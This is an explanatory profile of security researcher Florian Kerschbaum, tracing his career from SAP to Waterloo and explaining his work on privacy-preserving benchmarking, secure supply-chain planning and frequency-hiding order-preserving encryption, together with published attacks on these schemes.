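# Florian Kerschbaum: from SAP Research to security professor at Waterloo

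## Education, posts and honours

Florian Kerschbaum is a German computer scientist who works on data security and privacy. He was a researcher at SAP, the German business software company, from 2005 to 2016, and has taught at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, Canada, since 2017. Most of his research concerns how to use data when whoever does the computing should not be able to read it. His work covers companies that want to plan together while keeping their figures private, and databases that customers rent from a cloud provider. In recent years he has also studied the security of machine learning, including the hidden watermarks that can mark text or images as AI output.

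Ordinary encryption protects data in storage or in transit, but anyone who wants to calculate with the data has to decrypt it first. Computing on encrypted data removes that step, so the computing party can obtain a result from data it cannot read. For example, a firm may want a cloud provider to add 40 and 50 without learning either number. The firm picks a secret random number from 0 to 99 for each, say 17 and 61, adds it and keeps the last two digits, so the provider receives 57 and 11. The provider adds these and returns 68. The firm then subtracts its secret numbers to get the right total (68 − 17 − 61 = −10, which is 90 when the count wraps round at 100). The provider has learned nothing, since any two numbers below 100 could have turned into 57 and 11. This method saves the firm no work, because it has to add up its own secret numbers, but real schemes avoid that with a single short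 key. Searching and sorting are harder than adding, and practical schemes usually allow some leakage to make them fast. Leakage is what an observer can still learn about protected data from the ciphertexts (the encrypted values), from the pattern of access to them, or from the results. If a scheme always turns the same salary into the same ciphertext, the provider can find matching records quickly, but it can also count how many people earn the same.

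Kerschbaum is fairly blunt about the limits of security. In the abstract of *Joins Over Encrypted Data*, a talk he gave as a prizewinner, he warned that "any side information can destroy the security of the encryption". On his web page, he describes his systems as achieving "(some) provable security guarantees", with the brackets his own.

### From Mannheim to SAP

Kerschbaum received a bachelor's degree in 1997 from Berufsakademie Mannheim, a German college whose students alternate between lectures and a job at a company. TU Dresden's *Dr. Florian Kerschbaum* uses this older name, while the University of Waterloo lists the college as Mannheim Cooperative State University. He then received a master's degree from Purdue University in Indiana. Kerschbaum gives the year as 2000, but the University of Waterloo's *Florian Kerschbaum* and the Balsillie School of International Affairs' *Florian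 Kerschbaum* give 2001.

In the United States, Kerschbaum found the subject he has mostly stayed with, and he credits Mikhail Atallah, a Purdue professor and co-founder of the start-up Arxan Technologies. Atallah encouraged him to take a doctorate, according to *Meet Waterloo’s Trailblazer in Cybersecurity and Privacy Research* (Singh, 2024). Atallah came from the theory of algorithms and, as Kerschbaum put it, "wanted to do all these private algorithms". Such algorithms let two parties find out, for example, which of them has made the higher bid without either revealing the amount. The two men also worked together on a 2001 Purdue paper about hiding watermarks in text. From 2002 to 2004, Kerschbaum was a software architect at Arxan in San Francisco.

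The doctorate had to wait until he was back in Germany. He joined SAP in Karlsruhe in 2005 and received his doctorate from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in 2010, having worked full time for the company throughout, according to the University of Waterloo's *Florian Kerschbaum awarded 2022 Faculty of Mathematics Golden Jubilee Research Excellence Award* (2022). The thesis and his SAP projects of those years dealt with secure computation among businesses that do not trust each other. Waterloo gives his SAP title as chief research expert for the whole period from 2005 to 2016. He probably reached it late, since TU Dresden, in a profile from the winter of 2011/12, summed up his career so far as research architect, project leader, software architect and developer. (That summary also covers spells at Siemens, Intel and Digital Equipment, to which it attaches no dates.)

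That winter he was interim holder of the chair in data protection and data security at the university in Dresden. By then he had more than 60 publications and 40 patent applications. The number of patent applications probably reflects his background in an industrial laboratory.

It is less clear how much of the SAP research reached customers. Kerschbaum told Singh he had established the applied cryptography and anonymisation practices in SAP's security research labs. CS-Can/Info-Can's *Waterloo Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute*, an award citation from Canada's professional society for computer science, credits him with research in products that ship worldwide. Mark Giesbrecht, who directed Waterloo's computer science school at the time, named SAP and Microsoft as adopters in the University of Waterloo's *Florian Kerschbaum receives 2019 Outstanding Young Computer Science Researcher Award*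 (2020). The Balsillie School mentions databases, supply chain management and the tracking of goods by radio tag. These accounts are all congratulatory and include no product names.

Kerschbaum's list of alumni includes nine people who earned doctorates at seven German universities. Each had a co-adviser at a university, and seven finished after Kerschbaum had left for Canada. Marek Jawurek, one of the early graduates, won the dissertation award of SIGSAC, the security group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), for work on smart electricity meters. He and Kerschbaum designed protocols that let a supplier bill a household without seeing its consumption data and prevent the household from cheating by misreporting.

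### Waterloo and its security institute

Kerschbaum moved to Canada after Mahesh Tripunitara, whom he knew from graduate school at Purdue, told him that Waterloo was hiring and urged him to apply. Tripunitara is now a professor of electrical and computer engineering at Waterloo. Kerschbaum joined the university in 2017 as an associate professor, skipping the junior rank at which most North American academics begin, and became a full professor on 1 July 2022.

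His graduate courses roughly show how his interests changed. In autumn 2017 he taught a seminar on encryption in databases, artificial intelligence and distributed systems. Two years later he taught a course on security and privacy for AI and machine learning, and in winter 2025 he taught one on security and privacy in machine learning.

In 2018 Kerschbaum became the first executive director of the Waterloo Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute (CPI). The University of Waterloo said at the launch that the institute could draw on 88 researchers in six faculties. Its job was to find new approaches to security and privacy, train students, and work with companies and government. The founding partner was Symcor, which sells services to financial institutions. The Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) had already promised the university a laboratory and $1.78 million for research in January 2018, according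 to CNW's *RBC to open a cybersecurity lab and fund new research* (2018).

Singh attributes the National Cybersecurity Consortium, a graduate scholarship and a shared computing cluster named Chippie to Kerschbaum's directorship. Singh was writing for the institute itself, so these claims need checking against other records.

The sources mostly support the claim that Kerschbaum co-founded the National Cybersecurity Consortium. The National Cybersecurity Consortium (2022) says it was founded in 2020 by the cybersecurity centres of five universities: Concordia, Ryerson, Calgary, New Brunswick and Waterloo. The University of Calgary's *National Cybersecurity Consortium* gives the same year and founders, and a federal government release, CNW's *Le gouvernement du Canada annonce la prochaine phase de renforcement du réseau*, also says five university centres founded it in 2020. These accounts do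 not mention Kerschbaum, but he was running the Waterloo centre that year. Charmaine Dean, the university's vice-president for research, wrote that he had "co-established" the consortium, in a memo that makes up much of the University of Waterloo's *New Executive Director for Cybersecurity and Privacy Institute* (2021).

At that point the consortium was still preparing an application to the federal government. In February 2022 the government agreed to provide up to $80 million over four years for it to lead the Cyber Security Innovation Network, a national programme for research, training and commercialisation. By then N. Asokan had been director of the CPI for nine months and represented Waterloo in the consortium's executive group. The University of Waterloo (2026) credits Asokan, too, with a key role in setting up the consortium. Kerschbaum therefore seems to have been one of several founders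 and to have handed over before the funding came.

According to Singh (2025), in *Matthew Regehr receives 2025 CPI Graduate Excellence Scholarship*, the scholarship began in 2019, well within Kerschbaum's term, and was worth $10,000 in 2025.

Kerschbaum's role in the cluster is less clear. The University of Waterloo's *Chippie cluster* describes a set of machines with graphics processors that CPI members and their associates can reserve. Dean's 2021 memo lists "making CPI compute servers available to CPI researchers" among Asokan's new initiatives. Perhaps Kerschbaum acquired the hardware and Asokan opened it to everyone. Dean does not name the machines, so they may not be the same ones.

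Asokan, a systems security researcher who had worked for years in the laboratories of IBM and Nokia, took over on 1 May 2021 and served until November 2025. The economist Anindya Sen stood in during a sabbatical, according to the University of Waterloo's *CPI is pleased to announce new interim Executive Director* (2024). Adam Molnar, from the department of sociology and legal studies, became interim director for a year in January 2026, according to the university's *CPI welcomes new Interim Executive Director* (2026).

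### Research money and a company

Kerschbaum's early Canadian funding was for a subject he had worked on before moving to Canada. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* lists a $120,000 grant to him from January 2018, titled "Systems for Computation on Encrypted Data". According to the grant summary, customers hesitate to use cloud computing because the provider, a malicious insider or a hacker might see their private information.

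In 2019 he became the NSERC/RBC Industrial Research Chair in Data Security, a post he held until 2025. NSERC is the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, Canada's federal funding agency for those fields, and the bank RBC was the industrial partner. The programme described in NSERC's *Florian Kerschbaum* extends well beyond encrypted databases to data throughout the life of a machine learning system, from the training examples to the model and its predictions. One aim was to test whether watermarks that owners use to trace where data came from can withstand attack. Another was to limit what thieves can infer from stolen data with machine learning. RBC expected practical results, and NSERC's summary mentions applications useful to the sponsor as well as breakthroughs.

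One such application seems to be the Virtual Clean Room, a platform on which several parties can share data. Invest Ontario, the province's investment agency, credits Kerschbaum with designing it in partnership with RBC and Microsoft, and says the bank can use it to make clients personalised offers while keeping their data confidential. RBC's account is less clear about who designed it. Eddy Ortiz, a vice-president at the bank, spoke in 2024 of "our virtual clean room, Arxis", and praised Waterloo as a collaborator on a different technique, federated learning, in which several parties train a model together without pooling their data.

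Ortiz was commenting on a March 2024 grant of $2 million that Kerschbaum, as principal investigator, and Asokan, as co-principal investigator, received through the Ontario Research Fund for work on data security in financial technology and manufacturing. The University of Waterloo's *Florian Kerschbaum receives $2 million grant from ORF to enhance data security* (2024) lists RBC, Intel and the National Research Council of Canada as further supporters. The university expects the project to train dozens of students over five years.

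The project is based on a distinction between intentional and unintentional leakage. Anyone who publishes a statistic means to release some information, but readers may be able to work out more than the publisher intended. For example, a department of ten people might publish an average salary of $50,000, then publish $48,000 after one of them leaves. Neither average reveals anyone's salary by itself, but together they show that the person who left earned $68,000 (10 × $50,000 − 9 × $48,000). Encrypting the salaries during the calculation would not prevent this, because the leak comes from the published averages. Kerschbaum described the aim as a better trade-off between utility, privacy and efficiency across the whole of data science, which is more modest and more believable than a promise to prevent leaks altogether.

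He has also brought computing on encrypted data back into business as a co-founder of Kryptos Matching. In May 2024 the company launched its first product, a system that checks people's identity from biometric data. Such systems store a template when a user enrols and compare it with a fresh sample at each login. The stored templates are an attractive target for attackers, and people cannot change their biometric data as they would a leaked password. Ordinary encryption does not solve the problem, because two samples from the same person are never quite identical, and the system would have to decrypt them to judge how close they are. Kryptos Matching keeps both template and sample encrypted and compares them without decrypting them. Singh classifies the product as keystroke authentication, which recognises people by the way they type. Companies were testing it in mid-2024, but Singh does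 not name them or give the error rates and running times that a bank would need to decide whether to use it.

### Honours

Kerschbaum received his first major honours in 2019. The ACM named him a Distinguished Scientist for his scientific contributions. (The University of Waterloo's *Professor Florian Kerschbaum recognized by ACM as 2019 Distinguished Member* (2019) uses the general name of the grade.) The same year he won the Outstanding Young Computer Science Researcher Award of CS-Can/Info-Can, which recognises excellent research by faculty members within ten years of their doctorate. He was eligible 22 years after finishing his first degree because he had taken his doctorate in mid-career.

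In 2020 he became a fellow of the Balsillie School of International Affairs, also in Waterloo. The school publishes no citation for him, and the fellowship seems more like an affiliation than a prize. In 2022 he received the Golden Jubilee Research Excellence Award, which Waterloo's Faculty of Mathematics created in 2017 to mark the faculty's fiftieth anniversary. It gives faculty members $2,500 for outstanding research contributions. He holds a David R. Cheriton Faculty Fellowship, an honour within Waterloo's school of computer science, from 2024 to 2027.

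Kerschbaum is not on the Vector Institute's affiliate lists (Vector Institute, 2018, 2019) or its research roster of June 2026. Many AI researchers in Ontario have a second affiliation with the institute, which is in Toronto.

His most senior and most recent distinction is his election as a Fellow of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) for 2026. Fellow is the IEEE's highest grade of membership. The IEEE Computer Society's list gives the citation as "for contributions to data security and privacy". The University of Waterloo's *Florian Kerschbaum named a 2026 Fellow of IEEE* (2025) is more specific, describing his encrypted databases and his work on AI watermarking. By the university's count, his publications had more than 9,800 citations by December 2025, up from more than 6,000 in July 2022. Over the same period, his h-index rose from 44 to 58, meaning that 58 of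 his papers had at least 58 citations each.

He is now shrinking his research group. In a notice to applicants on his web page, he offers a few remaining places to graduate students who want to work on security and privacy in data science, "preferably using cryptography".

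## Secure computation for businesses that do not trust each other

Businesses use benchmarking to compare their performance with that of their competitors. For example, a carmaker trying to cut costs might want to know how long other carmakers take to assemble an engine, but no carmaker wants to reveal its own figure. Traditionally, each firm sends its figures to a third party, such as an industry association, which calculates the averages and which every firm has to trust. In his 2010 dissertation, *A Privacy-Preserving Benchmarking Platform*, Kerschbaum tried to remove the need for that trust by hiding each firm's figures from the other firms and from the company running the service. He described the system and its tests in *Secure and Sustainable Benchmarking in Clouds* (2011).

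The system combines homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation. In homomorphic encryption, an operation on ciphertexts produces the encryption of a matching operation on the plaintexts. Kerschbaum used a scheme that Pascal Paillier published in 1999, in which multiplying two ciphertexts gives an encryption of the sum of their plaintexts: D(E(x) · E(y)) = x + y, where E encrypts and D decrypts. With a toy key made from the primes 3 and 5, 158 is one encryption of 2 and 154 is one encryption of 3. Their product, 24,332, leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 225 (the square of 3 × 5), and 32 decrypts to 5. Anyone can also multiply a hidden number by a known one by raising its ciphertext to the power of the known number. The scheme cannot multiply two hidden numbers, and it has no built-in way to compare them. Craig Gentry had published a fully homomorphic scheme, one that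 can evaluate any function, in 2009, but Kerschbaum considered it too slow.

Secure multi-party computation is a protocol that lets several parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Kerschbaum, Schröpfer and colleagues (2011), in *Secure collaborative supply-chain management*, explain it with three people who want to add up their numbers. Alice has 5, Bob has 8 and Charlie has 4. Alice picks a random number, 100, adds her own and sends Bob 105. Bob adds his number and sends Charlie 113. Charlie adds his and sends 117 back to Alice, who subtracts 100 and announces the total, 17, without anyone having seen another person's number.

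With homomorphic encryption, one party can do the calculation alone, but only if the scheme supports the necessary operations. In secure multi-party computation, all the parties take part, and they can compute any function if they exchange enough messages. Cryptographers call such a protocol secure if each party learns only what it could work out from its own input and the result. They prove this by showing that someone who knew only that input and result could convincingly imitate all the messages the party received. The proofs usually assume either "semi-honest" parties, who follow the protocol but record everything they see, or "malicious" ones, who may do anything.

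### Comparing two encrypted numbers

In Kerschbaum's system, the firms in a group share one decryption key, which the provider does not have. They communicate only with the provider. Each firm encrypts its figure and sends it in, and the provider multiplies the ciphertexts to get the encrypted total. The provider then adds a random number under encryption and asks the firms to decrypt the sum. It subtracts the random number from the result and announces the total, which each firm divides by the number of members to get the average. The provider and any one firm could together decrypt everything. Kerschbaum acknowledged this weakness, but found that protecting against it made the protocol too slow.

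An average needs only addition, but a median needs sorting, so someone has to find out which of two encrypted figures is smaller. Kerschbaum's solution was to blind the difference between them. The provider picks a random number r and a second one, r′, which is at least 0 and smaller than r. It then computes an encryption of r(x − y) + r′, which Paillier's scheme allows because r and r′ are known to the provider. A firm decrypts the result, and only the sign answers the question. With x = 30, y = 50, r = 7 and r′ = 3, the result is 7 × (30 − 50) + 3 = −137. It is negative, so x is smaller. (The scheme has no negative numbers, so the upper half of its range stands in for them.)

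The firm that sees −137 cannot tell how far apart the figures are. A difference of −2 would have given the same result with r = 70 and r′ = 3. Without r′, the firm would have seen −140, an exact multiple of the true difference and so a clue to its size. Because r′ is smaller than r, adding it can never turn a negative result positive.

Becher, Beck and Strufe (2019), in *An Enhanced Approach to Cloud-based Privacy-preserving Benchmarking*, describe how the dissertation's protocol computes a median from these comparisons. The provider shuffles the figures, so each firm receives the blinded comparisons for one figure without knowing whose it is. The firm counts the signs to learn that figure's rank. The provider then offers each firm two ciphertexts, one containing the figure it ranked plus a random mask and the other containing only the mask. The firm that found the middle rank gets the masked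 figure, and the others get only masks. A technique called oblivious transfer keeps the provider from learning which ciphertext each firm received. The firms re-encrypt what they received and send it back. The provider multiplies the results together and removes the masks, which leaves the encrypted median.

The comparison leaks a little information, because a large result makes a large difference more likely. To reduce this leakage, Kerschbaum chose the length of r at random before choosing its digits. He could not calculate the remaining leakage exactly, but he estimated from a large experiment that a single comparison leaks 0.11 bit when the differences are 16 bits long and r is 512 bits, drawn from a normal distribution.

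Kerschbaum admitted that the method is less secure than other cryptographic comparisons and fits no existing formal security model. He defended it mainly for its speed. A rival method by Marc Fischlin encrypts every bit of a number separately, so the provider can no longer add whole numbers. With blinding, one scheme that needs fairly little computation can both add and compare. Kerschbaum also thought an honest measurement of leakage was better than a weak proof, and called the proof behind a similar proposal "questionable".

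This trade-off seems reasonable for one comparison, but ranking 45 firms takes about 2,000 comparisons (45 × 45). Each firm sees 45 that concern the same hidden figure, and Kerschbaum's article gives no estimate of what these reveal together. Becher and colleagues kept the blinded comparison and say they proved their version secure against semi-honest parties, which is hard to reconcile with Kerschbaum's account of the comparison.

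### What encryption cannot prevent

Even with perfect encryption, two published averages can reveal a single firm's figure. If firms A, B and C average 20, their total is 60, and if A and B alone average 15, their total is 30, so C's figure must be 30. Kerschbaum considered letting the provider avoid dangerous combinations of groups, or letting firms refuse to join them, but one firm's choice can make another firm's group unsafe. He settled on a strict rule that a firm may belong to only one peer group for each figure.

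The groups also need a minimum size, and their members should be similar enough for a useful comparison. Kerschbaum therefore adapted a standard clustering algorithm to group firms by characteristics they do not mind disclosing. If a group is too small, the algorithm moves the nearest firms from other groups into it until it is big enough.

Lying is harder to deal with, since nobody can audit an encrypted figure. Suppose three firms have figures of 10, 20 and 30. If the third firm reports 60, the published average is 30 instead of 20. The lie misleads its competitors, but the firm can still find the true average by replacing the false figure in the total with the real one. Maximums have a similar problem, but medians and top quartiles do not, because the liar cannot undo the effect of its lie on them. Kerschbaum wrote that his application used statistics of this safer kind, although the dissertation's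 protocol, as Becher and colleagues describe it, also computes the mean and the maximum.

The provider could cheat too. It could send out each firm's original ciphertext for decryption instead of the encrypted result, read all the inputs and then publish the correct statistics without anyone noticing. To prevent this, the firms check that they all received the same ciphertext. If they did, the provider can have only one value decrypted at that step, and it needs that decryption to deliver the result.

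### Speed, and what SAP used

Kerschbaum tested the system with 5 to 45 clients and simulated network delays of up to 100 milliseconds each way, roughly the delay between Germany and Japan. At first the server called the clients one after another. With 45 clients and the longest delay, communication took almost half of the running time. Once the server handled the clients in parallel, that share fell to 6%.

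The encryption itself added much more computing time. The same statistics take 15 milliseconds on unencrypted data, while the secure version took roughly 15 minutes, about 60,000 times as long. This hardly matters for quarterly benchmarking, because the provider can run the calculation in the background and firms can look up the results whenever they like. Kerschbaum expected more complicated computations to be too slow, and he expected industry to look for alternatives if cryptography did not speed up soon enough.

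He called the system a prototype, but in the same article he described a Danish auction system as "the only other practically deployed secure computation", which implies that his own was in use. Later evidence suggests it had not become SAP's standard. When Becher and colleagues looked at adding private benchmarking to SAP's product costing software in 2019, the company's existing benchmarking service still relied on a trusted third party. They compared several approaches, chose the dissertation's protocol, added quartiles and built another prototype. They tested it with up to 60 firms and extrapolated that 300, the largest group in the existing service, would take about seven hours with a 2,048-bit key and a slow connection. That was well within the 24-hour limit Kerschbaum had suggested, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of firms, so much larger groups would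 exceed that limit.

Pennekamp, Sapel and colleagues doubt that designs of this kind suit real benchmarking. In *Revisiting the Privacy Needs of Real-World Applicable Company Benchmarking*, they object that the firms have to stay online through several rounds, and that Kerschbaum's protocols only compare finished figures, when calculating a useful figure can be most of the work. In their example from injection moulding, one measure of equipment performance takes 23 inputs and 83 arithmetic steps. Each firm could do those steps itself, but then the analyst who designed the formula would have to disclose it to them. This criticism is fair where analysts sell their formulas, but it matters less for simple figures such as assembly time.

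### Supply chains

Kerschbaum moved on from benchmarking to joint planning. He coordinated SecureSCM, an EU-funded project that ran from February 2008 to January 2011. The University of Salento, a participant, reports a budget of about €3.5 million and eight partners, including SAP. Firms in a supply chain can save money by planning production, storage and transport together. Joint planning requires data on each firm's costs and capacities, but a customer that learns a supplier's costs can use them in the next price negotiation.

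The project's case study was the supply chain for a shroud nozzle, a turbine part in aircraft engines. When the engine maker needed extra parts at short notice, the nozzle manufacturer had to use an outside firm that charged about ten times the normal cost. Its regular suppliers might have had spare capacity but were unwilling to disclose it. The partners wrote the search for the cheapest plan as a linear program, a problem in which the cost and the limits are weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. They solved it with secret sharing, which splits each number into random pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined.

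Kerschbaum and colleagues ran the protocol on eight servers. It took 41 minutes on a fast local network and just over an hour on a simulated long-distance one. The protocol revealed how many steps the solver took. As in benchmarking, a firm could still enter false data, so the project also studied rewards and penalties to discourage this.

SecureSCM seems to have produced prototypes rather than a product. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, describes a plan to build prototypes, measure their performance and find out what would make users accept them. On SESAR Lab's *SecureSCM* page, the project's partners in Milan also describe the goal as a prototype tested under real-world constraints. By the end, the companies in the case study had "expressed an interest in ultimately adopting the system". In *Optimizations for Risk-Aware Secure Supply Chain Master Planning*, Schröpfer, Kerschbaum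 and colleagues still considered performance critical for problems of realistic size.

### The speed-up and its critics

The University of Waterloo credits Kerschbaum, as the project's coordinator, with leading an improvement in linear programming over encrypted data "by more than five orders of magnitude". The figure probably comes from Dreier and Kerschbaum's 2011 paper, *Practical Privacy-Preserving Multiparty Linear Programming Based on Problem Transformation*. They solved a supply chain problem with 282 variables in about 25 minutes, and estimated that their implementation of an earlier protocol by Tomas Toft would have needed seven years. By that estimate, their method was about 147,000 times faster, but it does not give the same protection as Toft's.

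Toft's protocol runs the whole solver on secret data. Dreier and Kerschbaum instead disguised the problem and gave it to an ordinary solver on an untrusted server. For example, if the best plan is to make 40 units and the firms secretly halve the quantity and add 7, the server's answer is 27. The firms then recover the true answer as 2 × (27 − 7) = 40. The real method uses random matrices, which also shuffle the variables and mix the limits together. Dreier and Kerschbaum expected the method to leak some information, but argued that this would be acceptable in many applications if the leakage was "small and bounded". They calculated that an attacker's chance of guessing the solution was less than 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴⁰⁹.

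Laud and Pankova, two researchers at the Estonian company Cybernetica, soon found ways to undo such disguises. Their attacks, published in *New Attacks against Transformation-Based Privacy-Preserving Linear Programming* (2013), used the geometry of the problem, which the disguises largely preserve. *Advances in Secure Multiparty Protocols* (2014), a report from a later EU project, UaESMC, explains how the attacks work. To turn a limit into an equation, the method adds a "slack" variable for the distance between the plan and the limit. If a quantity of 20 is disguised by adding a secret 7, the disguised number is 27 and has a new limit, because it must be at least 7. The slack is then 27 − 7 = 20, which is the original quantity. Dreier and Kerschbaum had noticed this, so they rescaled and shuffled the slack variables to make them hard to identify. The attackers could still identify them by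 their relation to the other variables.

After removing the shift, an attacker still has to undo the scaling. The attack in the UaESMC report undoes it when all the limits are inequalities and the attacker is a participant who knows at least two of them. Supply chain problems consist mostly of equations, so the attack may not have recovered everything in Dreier and Kerschbaum's own example.

Laud and Pankova (2013), in *On the (Im)possibility of Privately Outsourcing Linear Programming*, proposed a stricter test. A disguise passes if an attacker who chooses two problems with the same size, the same solution and the same range for each variable cannot tell which one the firms have disguised. They concluded that no disguise of the known kinds could pass and that running the solver under cryptography was the only viable approach. Their argument depends on assumptions about how such disguises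 behave, and they left room for "radically new ideas".

The tiny probability in the 2011 paper was a weak safeguard, because Dreier and Kerschbaum had calculated the leakage of each part of the disguise separately, although they had named the connections between the parts as a likely point of attack. The secret-sharing protocol from the nozzle study is less spectacular than the famous speed-up but sounder, because it does not depend on a disguise and so is not affected by these attacks.

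### Compilers and electricity meters

Writing such protocols by hand is slow and error-prone. Kerschbaum worked on a programming language for them, called L1, with Axel Schröpfer, a doctoral student at Freiburg whom he co-supervised until 2012. L1 resembles C or Java, but has built-in commands for homomorphic encryption, secret sharing and sending messages. All parties run the same program, except for passages marked for a single party. In one short example, every party sends its piece of a secret to the first party, which combines the pieces and prints the result. Programmers can reveal intermediate results to save time, but must judge whether doing so is safe. Kerschbaum and colleagues used L1 to build and compare protocols during SecureSCM.

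Kerschbaum also worked on compilers that automate more of the protocol design. The programmer describes the calculation as if a trusted person would do it, and the compiler turns the description into a protocol. According to the University of Waterloo, he developed the first technique for optimising such programs in the source language, by mixing secure steps with steps that a party can do locally. For example, if two firms want to compare their total output, each can add up the output of its own factories locally, and only the final comparison needs cryptography. Given the factor of 60,000 in the benchmarking tests, it is worth moving even one step out of the secure part.

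Kerschbaum and Marek Jawurek, who received his doctorate from Erlangen-Nuremberg in 2013, applied similar ideas to household smart meters. These meters record electricity use at short intervals, and the readings can show when people are at home. To bill a household that uses 2 kilowatt-hours at 20 cents and 3 at 30 cents, the supplier needs only the total of €1.30, not the times of use. The protocols guard against cheating, since a household could otherwise understate that total. The two also covered totals across many households or over longer periods, and designed a way to check that customers who had agreed to change their consumption when asked had done so.

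### Two papers from 2026

Kerschbaum has continued this line of work at Waterloo. His web page lists *Private Data Imputation*, a 2026 paper he wrote with Abdelkarim Kati and Marina Blanton for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Imputation means filling gaps in a data set with estimates based on other records. This is hard to do privately because the most useful records may belong to someone else.

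The other paper, with Onur Arpaci and Raouf Boutaba, is about detecting attacks on computer networks and appeared at NSDI, a conference on networked systems. An internet address that contacts one company may be harmless, but one that contacts ten companies in a day is suspicious. The companies could find such an address by pooling their connection logs, but doing so would also reveal their customers and partners. In over-threshold private set intersection, the paper's subject, the companies look only for addresses that appear in at least a set number of their logs.

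## Searching a database that stays encrypted

In his later years at SAP, Kerschbaum worked on encrypted cloud databases. A payroll department might want to list everyone who earns between €30,000 and €40,000, sort the list by salary and match its records with those in a table of departments (an operation called a join). The cloud provider has to do this without being able to read the salaries.

People who query a database expect an answer at once, unlike firms waiting for a benchmark. SAP's HANA database keeps its data in main memory for speed. The University of Waterloo describes homomorphic encryption as either too demanding for such databases or too limited in its functions. In *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015) still considered fully homomorphic encryption too inefficient to be of practical interest. In *Frequency-Hiding Order-Preserving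 Encryption*, Kerschbaum (2015) pointed out that under homomorphic encryption the provider does not know which records match, so it has to send back the whole database unless the customer limits the number of results.

Practical schemes therefore accept some leakage. Searchable encryption lets the provider find matching records without decrypting them. To search for salaries from 30,000 to 40,000, for example, the customer uses the secret key to make a search token, and the provider tests each record against it. Before the first search, the stored records reveal neither their values nor their order, but each search shows the provider which records matched. Testing every record is slow in a large table, and an index that speeds up the search may leak more. Kerschbaum mentions one design whose sorted index revealed the order of all the records.

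With order-preserving encryption, ciphertexts sort in the same order as the plaintexts. The provider can search them with the database's ordinary comparisons and indexes, without changes to the software. However, the provider sees the order of all the records before anyone runs a search. Most such schemes are also deterministic, so equal values get equal ciphertexts, which the provider can count. Kerschbaum gave the example of a gender column, which contains only two different ciphertexts. Since "female" comes before "male" alphabetically, the lower one must mean female.

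### Hiding repeated values

Kerschbaum's 2015 scheme gives repeated values different ciphertexts. A deterministic scheme might store the column 30, 30, 40, 50 as 64, 64, 96, 112, which shows that the first two entries are equal. Kerschbaum's scheme might store the same column as 64, 32, 96, 112.

The client, the customer's own computer, chooses these numbers using a search tree. If the ciphertexts lie between 0 and 128, the first 30 gets the middle number, 64. Because the second 30 equals the first, the client flips a coin to decide whether to put it below or above. Here it goes below and gets 32, halfway between 0 and 64. The 40 goes above 64 and gets 96, and the 50 gets 112, halfway between 96 and 128. If the second 30 had gone above, the column would have been 64, 96, 112, 120. Either way, both 30s stay below the 40.

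To find everyone who earns 30, the client asks for all ciphertexts from 32 to 64, which is an ordinary range query for the provider. Comparing records is more awkward. A search for everyone who earns more than Alice could also return colleagues with the same salary, because their ciphertexts may be higher than hers. The client can avoid this by first looking up Alice's salary, then searching above the highest ciphertext for that salary.

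Kerschbaum claimed that an attacker who sees only the ciphertexts cannot tell apart two columns whose ciphertexts could have the same order. For example, 30, 30, 40, 50 should look just like 10, 20, 30, 40. He argued that this makes large data sets safer. In a deterministic scheme, a growing column eventually contains every possible value, and the attacker only has to match the sorted ciphertexts to the sorted values. In his scheme, the number of columns that could have produced the same ciphertexts keeps growing.

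The drawback is that the client has to store the tree. Kerschbaum tested this on a simulated table of Germany's 80 million inhabitants, with first name, last name, date of birth and gender. The plaintext took up 7.9 gigabytes and the compressed tree data 534 megabytes, about a fifteenth as much. Most of the saving came from the names. For gender, the client had to store 232 megabytes to protect a column of 76 megabytes.

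He therefore added an "imperfect" version that reuses some ciphertexts. In a column with a million entries and only two values, this reduced the number of different ciphertexts by a factor of 900 to 17,000, depending on the settings. The reuse also leaks some frequency information, so the version he recommended for use does not meet his new definition of security.

SAP sought patents on the idea. The US application, Kerschbaum's *Frequency-Hiding Order-Preserving Encryption* (2017), names SAP as the applicant and him as the inventor. That application dates from 1 October 2015, less than two weeks before the conference where the paper appeared, according to the European Patent Office's *Frequency-Hiding Order-Preserving Encryption* (2017). A European application followed in September 2016.

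### What the order still gives away

At the same conference, Naveed and colleagues presented attacks on the older kinds of encryption. They encrypted patient data from 200 US hospitals and tried to recover it by comparing the encrypted columns with public statistics. With order-preserving encryption, they recovered details such as age and severity of disease for at least 80% of patients in at least 95% of the largest hospitals. Deterministic encryption that doesn't preserve order gave simple facts little protection, and in at least 99% of those hospitals they could tell whether each patient had died. They concluded that systems using these kinds of encryption should not hold medical records, and left randomised variants for future work.

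Grubbs, Sekniqi and colleagues (2016), in *Leakage-Abuse Attacks against Order-Revealing Encryption*, published the first attack on Kerschbaum's frequency-hiding scheme. They tested several schemes on lists of names, with these average results:

| Scheme | First names recovered | Last names recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The order-preserving scheme most used in practice | 99% | 97% |
| Kerschbaum's earlier deterministic scheme | 84% | 38% |
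| Kerschbaum's frequency-hiding scheme | 30% | 7% |
| Guessing the most common name every time | 5% | 1% |

The attack on the frequency-hiding scheme relies on where a common name should fall in a sorted list. Suppose 40% of men have first names that come before Michael in the alphabet, and 4% are called Michael. In a sorted column of 1,000 encrypted names, the Michaels should be roughly entries 401 to 440. When Grubbs and colleagues targeted only the ten most common names, they correctly identified 86% of the entries for first names and 76% for last names. Rare names were much harder to find, and the attack did poorly on birth dates and postal codes.

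This attack uses only the order, so no order-preserving scheme can fully prevent it. It also undermines the argument that larger data sets are safer. Kerschbaum counted how many columns could have produced the ciphertexts, but an attacker with good statistics knows that most of them are very unlikely. The attack allows for a margin of error, which is about 5% of the column's length for 1,000 records and 0.16% for a million, according to the formula of Grubbs and colleagues. A larger column is therefore easier to attack if the statistics are accurate.

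The scheme was still an improvement. In 2020 the University of Waterloo wrote that Kerschbaum's algorithms withstand the theft of a database copy "much better" than other order-preserving ones. The figures for names support this, although exposing 30% of the first names is still a poor result.

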